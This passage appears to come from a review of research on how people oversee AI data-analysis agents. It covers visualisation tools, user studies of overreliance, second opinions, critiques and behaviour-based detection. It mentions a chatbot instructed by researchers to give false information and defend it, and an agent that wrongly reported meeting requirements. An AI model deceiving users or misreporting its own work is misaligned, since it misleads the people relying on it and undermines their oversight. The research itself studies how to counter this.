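Xie and colleagues built WaitGPT, which draws the code as a diagram while the model writes it. Each table, operation and result becomes a node, and the nodes show details such as a table's size after each step. If a filter cuts a table from 5,000 rows to 40, the analyst can see the drop immediately. She can then change the filter in the diagram and rerun the code without asking the model to write it again.

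The diagram shows which columns, filters and thresholds the code uses. Interviewees had encountered errors in all of these, such as a wrong column or an outlier threshold that was too high. They had also encountered missing steps, such as calculating an average without excluding empty values. Missing steps are harder to spot in a diagram of the code because they have no node.

AdaLens (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is for longer runs in which several agents pursue different plans at once. Its main view is a storyline that runs from left to right. Each plan appears as a card, which turns into a summary with symbols for individual findings once the work is done. Each data column is a line that passes through the cards of the plans that use it, so the analyst can see which variables the agents use repeatedly.

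The analyst can mark a column or finding with "Focus" or "Ignore" to influence the next round of planning, or ask the agents to "Elaborate" on a finding. She can also add her own plan, and pause, rewrite or stop one plan while the others continue. She has to open the code behind a finding to check details such as exclusions and model settings.

Liu and colleagues describe two analysts using AdaLens on their own data. One wanted to understand an unexplained popularity score in a set of tweets. AdaLens proposed one plan for the numerical columns and another for the categorical and yes-or-no columns. He stopped the second plan before seeing any results from it, then asked for a formula based on three numerical columns. The formula accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the score. AdaLens let him make a choice that an agent would otherwise have made, but he never learned whether the other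 columns mattered.

The other analyst explored data from a single basketball game. AdaLens reported that blocked shots between two players were more frequent in the first period than in the third, and he asked it to elaborate, a command that makes the agents look for causes. Blocked shots between two players in one game are rare, so the difference could easily be chance, but the command doesn't include a check for this. Steering during a run can also make an analysis more selective, because an analyst can stop a plan as soon as its early results disappoint her.

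MUSE works alongside a separate data-science agent. It divides the agent's log into stages, such as cleaning and modelling, and describes each stage at five levels of detail:

1. The name of the stage.
2. A short summary of what the agent did.
3. A list of smaller steps.
4. The files, commands and settings used in each step.
5. The original code and output.

The analyst moves between levels with a slider. MUSE also checks each finished stage against 20 warning rules for problems such as deleting too many rows or joining tables without checking for duplicates. The analyst can ask about a step, have MUSE verify a result, or choose a suggested revision, which the agent carries out from that stage onwards.

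Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an invented sales manager who wants to forecast demand. The agent has deleted every row with a missing value. This may have removed the start of each product's history, where new variables that depend on earlier sales have no value. MUSE flags the deletion and offers three revisions. The manager picks "Keep rows with partial history" because it fits MUSE's explanation of the problem. Later, he asks MUSE to verify the model's R², a measure of how well its predictions fit the data. MUSE recalculates it and gets the same figure, which reassures him.

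His checks are partly circular, like the one in the November returns task. He judges the revision by the explanation that came with it, and the recalculation confirms the agent's arithmetic but doesn't show whether the test was suitable. For a forecast, he would also need to know whether the agent had tested the model on dates later than those in its training data.

| | WaitGPT | AdaLens | MUSE |
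|---|---|---|---|
| Choices it makes visible | Columns, filters and settings of each operation | Plans, findings and the columns behind them | Stages, steps and settings, with warnings |
| When the analyst can step in | While the code is running or afterwards | Throughout the run, though some requests wait for the next round | Throughout the run, by revising a stage |
| User study | 12 people | 12 students, no comparison group | 15 people in three groups |
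| Main results | Reported ease of spotting errors, control and confidence | Usability score, interviews and use of features | Task success, time, warnings fixed, confidence and trust |

### What users said about WaitGPT and AdaLens

The 12 participants in the WaitGPT study said that errors were easy to spot and that they felt more confident in the results. People can feel this way after finding one obvious error and missing others, so these self-reports can't replace a count of errors caught and missed.

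The 12 students who tried AdaLens spent 15 minutes on set tasks and 10 minutes exploring freely. They gave it a very high average usability score of 87 out of 100, although three needed extra guidance to finish the tasks. All 12 thought it would suit long analyses better than a chat, but they were comparing it with other tools from memory.

During free exploration, 11 of the 12 students went back to earlier findings and looked at the columns or evidence behind them. This is encouraging, because many of the ChatGPT users had ignored the code while it was running. One student said they could "immediately tell whether its direction had gone off track", but Liu and colleagues don't report how many errors the agents made or how many the students caught, so the study can't confirm this. Two students said they still had to keep up with the agents to steer them well.

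### MUSE compared with raw logs and plain summaries

 Chen and colleagues gave 15 people ordinary prediction tasks, without planting errors, and judged the finished work. Participants came from fields such as finance, botany and computer science, and six counted as experts because of their computing background. The researchers divided them into three groups of five:

- **Raw log.** Participants saw the agent's full output and could send it messages.
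- **DiLLS.** They saw summaries in three layers, modelled on an earlier system of that name, with the same kind of warnings as in MUSE. To check or fix a problem, they had to find the relevant files themselves.
- **MUSE.** They had the five levels, the warnings, and the tools for asking, verifying and revising.

Each person had 30 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn from a set of six that included predicting delivery times and predicting which customers would cancel a phone contract. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 for one task and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 for the other, and participants didn't know which model they were using. An attempt counted as successful if the analysis ran and the experimenters found no mistake in how it prepared the data or chose, trained and evaluated the model.

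| Outcome | Raw log | DiLLS | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26.2 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 17.0 minutes |
| Warnings raised | None | 39 | 36 |
| Warnings fixed per person | None to fix | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Confidence in the result, out of 7 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

(The paper doesn't label the three confidence averages. The table assumes that they follow the order of the groups, which fits its statement that MUSE users were the most confident.)

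MUSE users were significantly faster than people with raw logs, but their 1.6-minute lead over the DiLLS group could easily be due to chance. The difference between nine and five successful attempts is also uncertain. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.14 even when all the attempts are treated as independent. They may not have been, because two people accounted for four of the five failures with raw logs.

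All seven failed attempts in the experiment lasted the full 30 minutes, and all 23 attempts that ended sooner succeeded. Most of the failures were probably unfinished or rushed work, so the higher success rates may reflect faster progress more than better detection of errors. The six experts succeeded in all 12 of their attempts, including four with raw logs, so the summaries may mainly help people who can't follow the log.

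The comparison between MUSE and DiLLS is the most useful for judging trust. Both groups succeeded nine times out of ten, but MUSE users rated trust in the system and ease of verification significantly higher, even though they used the verification tool only five times in ten tasks. If the confidence averages are in the order assumed above, DiLLS users were also less confident than people with raw logs, who failed half the time, so confidence was a poor guide to whether the work was right.

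### Which warnings people acted on

The averages imply that MUSE users fixed 14 of their 36 warnings, while DiLLS users fixed 4 of 39. The tools for revising a step in place very likely explain the difference, since both groups got their warnings from the same detection method.

However, the experimenters passed nine of ten attempts in both groups, which means many of the unresolved warnings can't have been about anything they counted as a mistake. Fifty-six percent of all warnings were about code that assumed a column existed without checking, which does no harm if the column is there. The number of fixed warnings is therefore a poor measure of how many serious errors people corrected.

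Participants most often acted on warnings about how the agent had tested its model, asking for revisions seven times. MUSE shows one such warning when the agent evaluates a model on a single split of the data into training and test sets. Repeating the test on several splits usually gives a more reliable estimate, although a single split can be adequate for a large dataset. The agent used a single split because Chen and colleagues, who developed MUSE, had instructed it to do so to save time.

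These warnings are planning suggestions from a second AI system, and analysts can rely on them too much as well. The researchers don't report how often people followed a wrong warning. Warnings that required knowledge of the subject or the data's structure led to only two revisions.

The experiment also doesn't show how many of the agent's errors went uncorrected. Chen and colleagues write that results often looked complete but contained "silent errors", such as questionable assumptions that never caused a crash. They don't report how many of these remained at the end, and the number can't be inferred from the unresolved warnings, because some warnings were harmless and MUSE may have missed errors outside its 20 rules.

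### Following the agent is easier than judging it

A display can help people find out what an agent did. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people factual questions about completed runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. With a new display, participants took 90 seconds per question and answered 93 percent correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80 percent with an existing one. But an analyst who knows which columns an agent used may still not realise that they were the wrong ones.

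Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured that judgement directly in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Some tasks required the agent to find figures, make assumptions and calculate a result, although the tasks were not data analysis.

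In the first study, participants worked with the agent and could read its log, watch its browser and intervene. They ended with a wrong result in 16 of 31 completed attempts. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets, and participants got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none reached the correct answer.

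Ticket prices also changed from day to day. The three people who noticed this wanted to handle it differently, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. Deciding which price to use is a choice of method like those in an analysis plan, and the agent had made it without drawing attention to it.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the text and 65 percent with the specification. Participants used each design on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

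People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A sensible plan can hide mistakes in its execution, as when the clinical data agent wrote good plans but faulty code. Displays that summarise an analysis by stage, including the upper levels of MUSE, could also lead people to accept wrong answers because the steps look reasonable.

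### The same errors with more confidence

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full log. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

Accuracy was 77.1 percent with the new display and 72.9 percent with the log, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages make it possible to work out how many answers of each kind people accepted:

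| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer, out of 7 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The overreliance rate was 46 percent with both displays. Accuracy rose slightly, entirely because participants rejected fewer correct answers. They found errors about 40 seconds faster but didn't find more of them.

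With the ordinary log, people were less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the correct ones, and that doubt could have prompted them to check again. With the new display, they were about equally confident in the wrong and correct answers they accepted.

The study was small, and the display could have considerably reduced or increased overreliance. Even if all the judgements had been independent, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference in overreliance would be about 28 percentage points. The increase in confidence about wrong answers was only just distinguishable from chance. Participants could also search the web and do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

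The display's green ticks may have added to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Such a tick looks like the result of a check, although nobody has checked the agent's claim. Summaries that a language model writes from an agent's log can repeat the agent's mistakes in the same way.

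Participants valued the list of assumptions most for showing what else the agent could have done. One explained that with an agent's citations, "We can only validate by the path they go through". An analyst who follows a well-organised storyline or a series of summaries is similarly limited to checking the agent's path. She may understand every step of the agent's plan and correct several, but the display does little to help her think of a different one.

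## Second opinions, critiques and evidence without a verdict

A designer can change an agent's advice, rather than just organise how its steps are displayed, by adding a second opinion, attaching a critique, or showing the evidence without the AI's conclusion. In experiments, second opinions made people follow fewer wrong recommendations but reject more correct ones. Evidence without a conclusion avoided that problem at first, but it stopped helping once people had more practice. Most of this research concerns judgements other than data analysis, such as rating film reviews or checking facts. Only the study of critiques gave people a dataset to work with.

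### A second opinion on every recommendation

Lu and colleagues ran three experiments in which online workers decided whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each person judged the same 20 reviews, with recommendations from an AI model that was right about 15 of them. Some people also saw a second opinion from another worker, who had judged the reviews without seeing the AI's answers.

The first experiment had 428 participants. Three groups saw second opinions, which agreed with the AI 77, 51 or 30 percent of the time, and a comparison group saw none. All three groups showed less overreliance and more underreliance than the comparison group, and both differences were larger when the second opinions disagreed with the AI more often. Even in the group with the most agreement, overreliance was about 12 percentage points lower and underreliance about 6 points higher. Overall accuracy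 did not differ significantly, and the two groups with the most disagreement took longer.

Disagreement made people less likely to follow the AI, whether or not the AI was right, but agreement did not make them more likely to follow it. Lu and colleagues suspect that people used disagreement as a rough guide to the AI's accuracy, without working out who was right about each review.

Completion times support this suspicion. The median participant finished the first experiment in 176 seconds. Reading 20 reviews of at least 280 words each in that time would mean reading about 1,900 words per minute, so many participants can't have read them properly. An analyst who examines a plan in detail might make better use of a second opinion.

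In the second experiment, with 516 people, second opinions were labeled as coming from either another worker or another AI model. The label made no significant difference. Two of the four groups with second opinions were significantly less accurate than the group without them. All the second opinions actually came from human workers, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a second AI model makes the same mistakes as the first.

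### When fewer wrong choices are worth more rejected good ones

Whether a second opinion improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of correct recommendations, then:

Change in accuracy = (1 − p) × fall in overreliance − p × rise in underreliance

A fall of 12 points and a rise of 6.1 cancel out when the AI is right about 66 percent of the time. At 75 percent, as in the film experiments, people would lose about 1.6 points of accuracy, and at 90 percent they would lose 4.3. These figures assume that people react the same way to a better AI model, which they may not. But they illustrate Lu and colleagues' warning that second opinions are more likely to lower accuracy when the AI is more accurate.

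Lu and colleagues reply that reducing overreliance can still be the priority when the stakes are high. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but their consequences may differ. On these figures, with an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, second opinions would be worthwhile if following a wrong recommendation did at least 4.6 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

The harm from rejecting good advice about an analysis plan varies. An analyst may lose nothing by choosing a logistic model over an equally defensible Poisson model that was suggested, but she may leave a serious error in her results if she rejects advice to check for missing values.

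The third experiment, with 336 people, tested whether showing the second opinion only on request would reduce underreliance. About a third of those who had this option used it at least once. In the group where second opinions usually agreed with the AI, the 31 people who requested at least one had an overreliance rate of 47 percent, compared with 61 percent for similar people without the option. Their underreliance did not rise significantly.

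That is encouraging, but Lu and colleagues matched the two groups on characteristics such as age and education, not on how much they doubted the AI. People who ask for a second opinion may be more sceptical to begin with. Among everyone who had the option, including those who never used it, underreliance rose significantly, while overreliance fell, but not significantly.

Knowing when to ask for a second opinion also requires some sense of when the AI might be wrong. The 31 people asked for one on 51 percent of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47 percent of those it got right, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked reviews at random.

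Second opinions also cost money, whether they come from people or from extra AI models. Lu and colleagues suggest showing them only when the AI's confidence is low, or giving the majority view of several advisers. They also propose adding reasons, so people have something to judge besides the disagreement.

### Several analysis plans with reasons

For an analyst, the equivalent of a second opinion would be a second analysis plan. With the football data, one plan might use logistic regression and another a Poisson model. Each plan would include the reasons for choosing its model and the conditions that would make that model unsuitable.

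Each film review in the experiments had one correct label, so if two advisers disagreed, one was wrong. But two analysis plans can disagree and both be sound, as the agents with opposing beliefs about immigration showed, so the analyst should respond differently. Instead of losing trust in one plan, she could run both and report whether her conclusion changes. The main benefit would be less anchoring, which the film experiments did not measure.

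The plans would also have to differ in ways that matter. Two assistants trained on similar material might suggest different models but overlook the same control variable. Their agreement on everything except the model could then make the analyst overconfident.

People may not weigh the reasons they are given. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, showed fact-checkers two AI-written arguments side by side, one for and one against a sentence's accuracy. The fact-checkers were no more accurate than people without help. The two arguments contained twice as much text as any other form of help in the experiment, and the researchers think people may have stopped reading. They also note that they had not trained the model to argue for both sides.

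Researchers could give some analysts a plan that suggests a logistic model, others a plan that suggests a Poisson model, and a third group both plans, then count how many people in the third group run both models. If people in that group just picked whichever plan came first, the second plan would have added reading time without reducing the influence of the first.

### Evidence without the AI's verdict

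In the same research, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what happens when fact-checkers see only part of an AI's work. The sentences they checked came from answers by Google's Gemini. To check each sentence, a second AI model searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about the claims, and gave a judgement with a confidence score.

Ten groups averaging 72 people each checked the sentences. One group had no help, and each of the others saw the AI's work in a different form. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower. The AI judged only 60.5 percent of these correctly.

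| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| All of that, plus reasoning, judgement and confidence | 84% | about 46% (estimated) |

The 46 percent estimate comes from a logistic regression. When the AI was wrong, seeing its full output had a coefficient of −0.64, meaning the odds of a correct answer were 47 percent lower than without help. Someone who would be right 61.5 percent of the time unaided would be right about 46 percent of the time after seeing that output.

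Two other forms of help also did significant harm when the AI was wrong. Showing the full output without the confidence score had a coefficient of −0.77, equivalent to a fall from 61.5 to about 43 percent. Showing the judgement and confidence score without any evidence had a coefficient of −0.36, equivalent to a fall from 61.5 to about 53 percent.

When the AI was wrong, the groups that saw no judgement, only a judgement, or two opposing cases did not do significantly worse than unaided people. A judgement therefore seems to mislead people most when it comes with reasoning or a confidence score. The division is not sharp, though, because at least one of the non-significant declines was borderline, with a p-value of about 0.05.

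The screen warned people in several places that the AI could be wrong, but the warnings were not enough to prevent the problem, and neither was the notice about anchoring in the topic-labelling experiment. In a further test, a bonus for accurate answers didn't reduce overreliance on the AI's reasoning and judgement.

### How long the benefit of evidence lasted

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 67.3 to 73.3 percent (p = 0.023). The researchers compared nine forms of help with no help, so one p-value this low could be due to chance.

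A follow-up with more people also showed an improvement, but practice may explain much of it. Individuals given the quotations were right 75.1 percent of the time. However, people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so some had already practised the task. In a later round, practised fact-checkers without any help reached 74.1 percent on the same sentences.

In that later round, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the AI's full output reduced accuracy from 74.1 to 70.0 percent. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers must keep adapting the help as people's skills change. This suggests that data analysis designs that work with novices should be tested separately with experienced analysts.

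The best design also depends on the AI's accuracy, because withholding its judgement protects people from wrong advice but also deprives them of good advice. If people reacted as in the table above, showing the full output would lead to better results than showing quotations alone once the AI was right more than about 80 percent of the time.

Every form of help made people slower, and those with search results or quotations were among the slowest. Jain and colleagues' system limits the extra time by accepting the AI's judgement when its confidence is high and sending only the remaining sentences to people, who checked 15 percent of the full set of 1,918. Even when unaided fact-checkers decided those sentences by majority vote, the combined accuracy was 89.3 percent, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone.

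The system works only if the AI's confidence reflects its accuracy. That may be possible for a data-cleaning step with a correct answer. When two statistical models are both defensible, there is no correct answer against which to measure accuracy, and a high confidence score could just make analysts more likely to choose whichever model the AI recommends.

For the football data, an assistant that gave evidence without a verdict might show how often players received more than one red card from the same referee. It might also point out that the club column lists only one club per player. It would then leave the analyst to choose the model and decide whether to control for club.

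The evidence would need to come from the original data, not from tables the AI had already filtered. Jain and colleagues used a comparable safeguard in which software checked that each quotation matched the text from the web page. Accurate evidence can still influence an analyst through what it omits, such as the problem with the club column, just as an AI's draft plan can.

### Critiques of suggestions in a spreadsheet

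An assistant can also keep its recommendation and add an argument against it. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 people who made a shortlist from a spreadsheet. An AI suggested five criteria for ranking the rows, each on a card with a proposed level of importance. Participants could edit, apply or ignore the cards and add their own.

Half the participants also saw a short critique, or "provocation", on each card. For a card that favoured charities with detailed proposals, the critique might be that more detail does not guarantee success. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024), which describes the same approach, presents such critiques as a more specific alternative to notices like "AI can make mistakes."

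Shortlisting is much simpler than fitting a statistical model, but choosing and weighting the criteria is still a choice of method. Each of the 24 participants did one of two tasks that had no correct answer, either selecting charities for grants with priority for children or choosing bad films for a family film night. Twenty-two of them had a lot of experience with spreadsheets.

| Measure | With critiques | Without critiques |
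|---|---|---|
| Similarity of charity shortlists (1 = identical) | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of film shortlists | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Actions in the spreadsheet tool | 155 | 152 |
| Reflective-thinking score, out of 5 | 3.31 | 3.59 |
| Considered that the AI could be wrong, out of 5 | 3.08 | 4.08 |

The similarity of the shortlists comes closest to measuring anchoring. Everyone with the same task started from the same criteria, so more varied shortlists would suggest that the criteria had less influence. But only six people in each group did each task, and the differences were not statistically significant.

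Only the last difference in the table is significant. People who saw the critiques were less likely to report considering that the AI could be wrong. Drosos and colleagues found this surprising and saw it as a sign of possible overreliance on the critiques. If the AI criticises its own suggestions, people may assume that it has already found the important problems.

This result could also be due to chance. Three of the 30 questions in the two questionnaires about thinking showed a significant difference, and one or two would be expected to by chance alone. On the other two questions that showed a difference, people who received critiques were less likely to say that the task required them to understand the data or its subject.

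Participants' comments during the task were more favourable. A critique made one person realise that new charities would not have had time to build a track record. Another questioned an assumption that larger grants do proportionally more good. Such objections could improve an analysis plan, but the study doesn't show how often they led to better shortlists.

Drosos and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small. It had only a 47 percent chance of detecting even a large effect, and they estimate that about 52 participants would have raised that to 80 percent. Two of the charity criteria may also have acted as provocations for the comparison group, because they referred to information that was not in the spreadsheet and made several people think about what was missing.

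The researchers also argue that questionnaires miss some of the benefits. They describe a "productive confusion" in which a critique leaves people with more questions but leads them to reconsider the problem. One participant was confused by a critique of box-office figures and then gave the figures less importance. That may have been an improvement, but if confusion counts as a success, it is unclear what result would count against the critiques. A stricter test would be to plant a bad criterion and compare how many people in each group kept it.

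Reading critiques also takes attention. One participant was "used to seeing fluff (warning) text and ignoring it", and another lost track of earlier decisions because there was so much to consider. Critiques could be redundant for people who already knew the subject. Drosos and colleagues recommend more specific critiques that don't look like ordinary warnings. Some participants wanted a button to apply a critique's advice, which would save effort but also make it easier to accept a second AI suggestion without thinking.

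### Detecting overreliance from behaviour

Critiques and second opinions take up time even for people who already check carefully. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance that a system could use to time its interventions. They asked 77 people from two universities to complete tasks online with a chatbot based on GPT-4 while a browser extension recorded actions such as clicking, scrolling and copying.

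The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible but false information and to defend it if challenged. In three tasks, participants ranked items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the summary and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that ended up in the person's answer. For the ranking, it was based on how much worse the person did with the chatbot than without it.

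| Task | Associated with high overreliance | Associated with low overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes followed by edits |
| Article and trip | No matching pattern | Reading the task carefully at the start |
| Ranking | Returning to the chatbot's answer for each item | Reading the answer, then ranking the items alone |
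| Article | Broad scrolling and long pasted passages | Small edits in specific places |
| Ranking | A long pause before asking the chatbot, then adopting its answer | No matching pattern |

In the last pattern, people who paused and then turned to the chatbot still tended to adopt its answer, which suggests that hesitation alone offers little protection.

The study shows which behaviours were associated with overreliance, but not whether they caused it. The researchers used software to group similar stretches of activity lasting 10 to 60 seconds. Eighteen of the 54 groups that met their tests of reliability were associated with significantly high or low overreliance. The researchers gave each stretch the person's score for the whole task, so the score is not evidence that the person accepted an error during that stretch.

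Some patterns also overlap with the outcome they are meant to predict. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs from a chatbot full of planted errors will end up with many of those errors in the answer. Copying is an even weaker sign in data analysis, because people normally copy code and an agent may write directly into the notebook. More useful signs might be whether the analyst opened the original table before accepting a result, or wrote down her own steps before asking for a plan. This study did not include data analysis or examine either of these signs.

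Liu and colleagues argue that intervening only when necessary would avoid the drawbacks of measures that apply to everyone. For example, explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and measures that force people to think can make them reject good advice. But a system that monitors behaviour would have to record much of what analysts do and would sometimes interrupt people who were working sensibly.

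Those interruptions could be frequent even with a fairly good detector. If analysts accepted 20 of every 100 suggestions without adequate checking, a detector that caught 70 percent of these but also flagged 20 percent of the others would flag 14 careless decisions and 16 sound ones. It might be unable to distinguish an experienced analyst who recognises good code at a glance from someone who hasn't read it.
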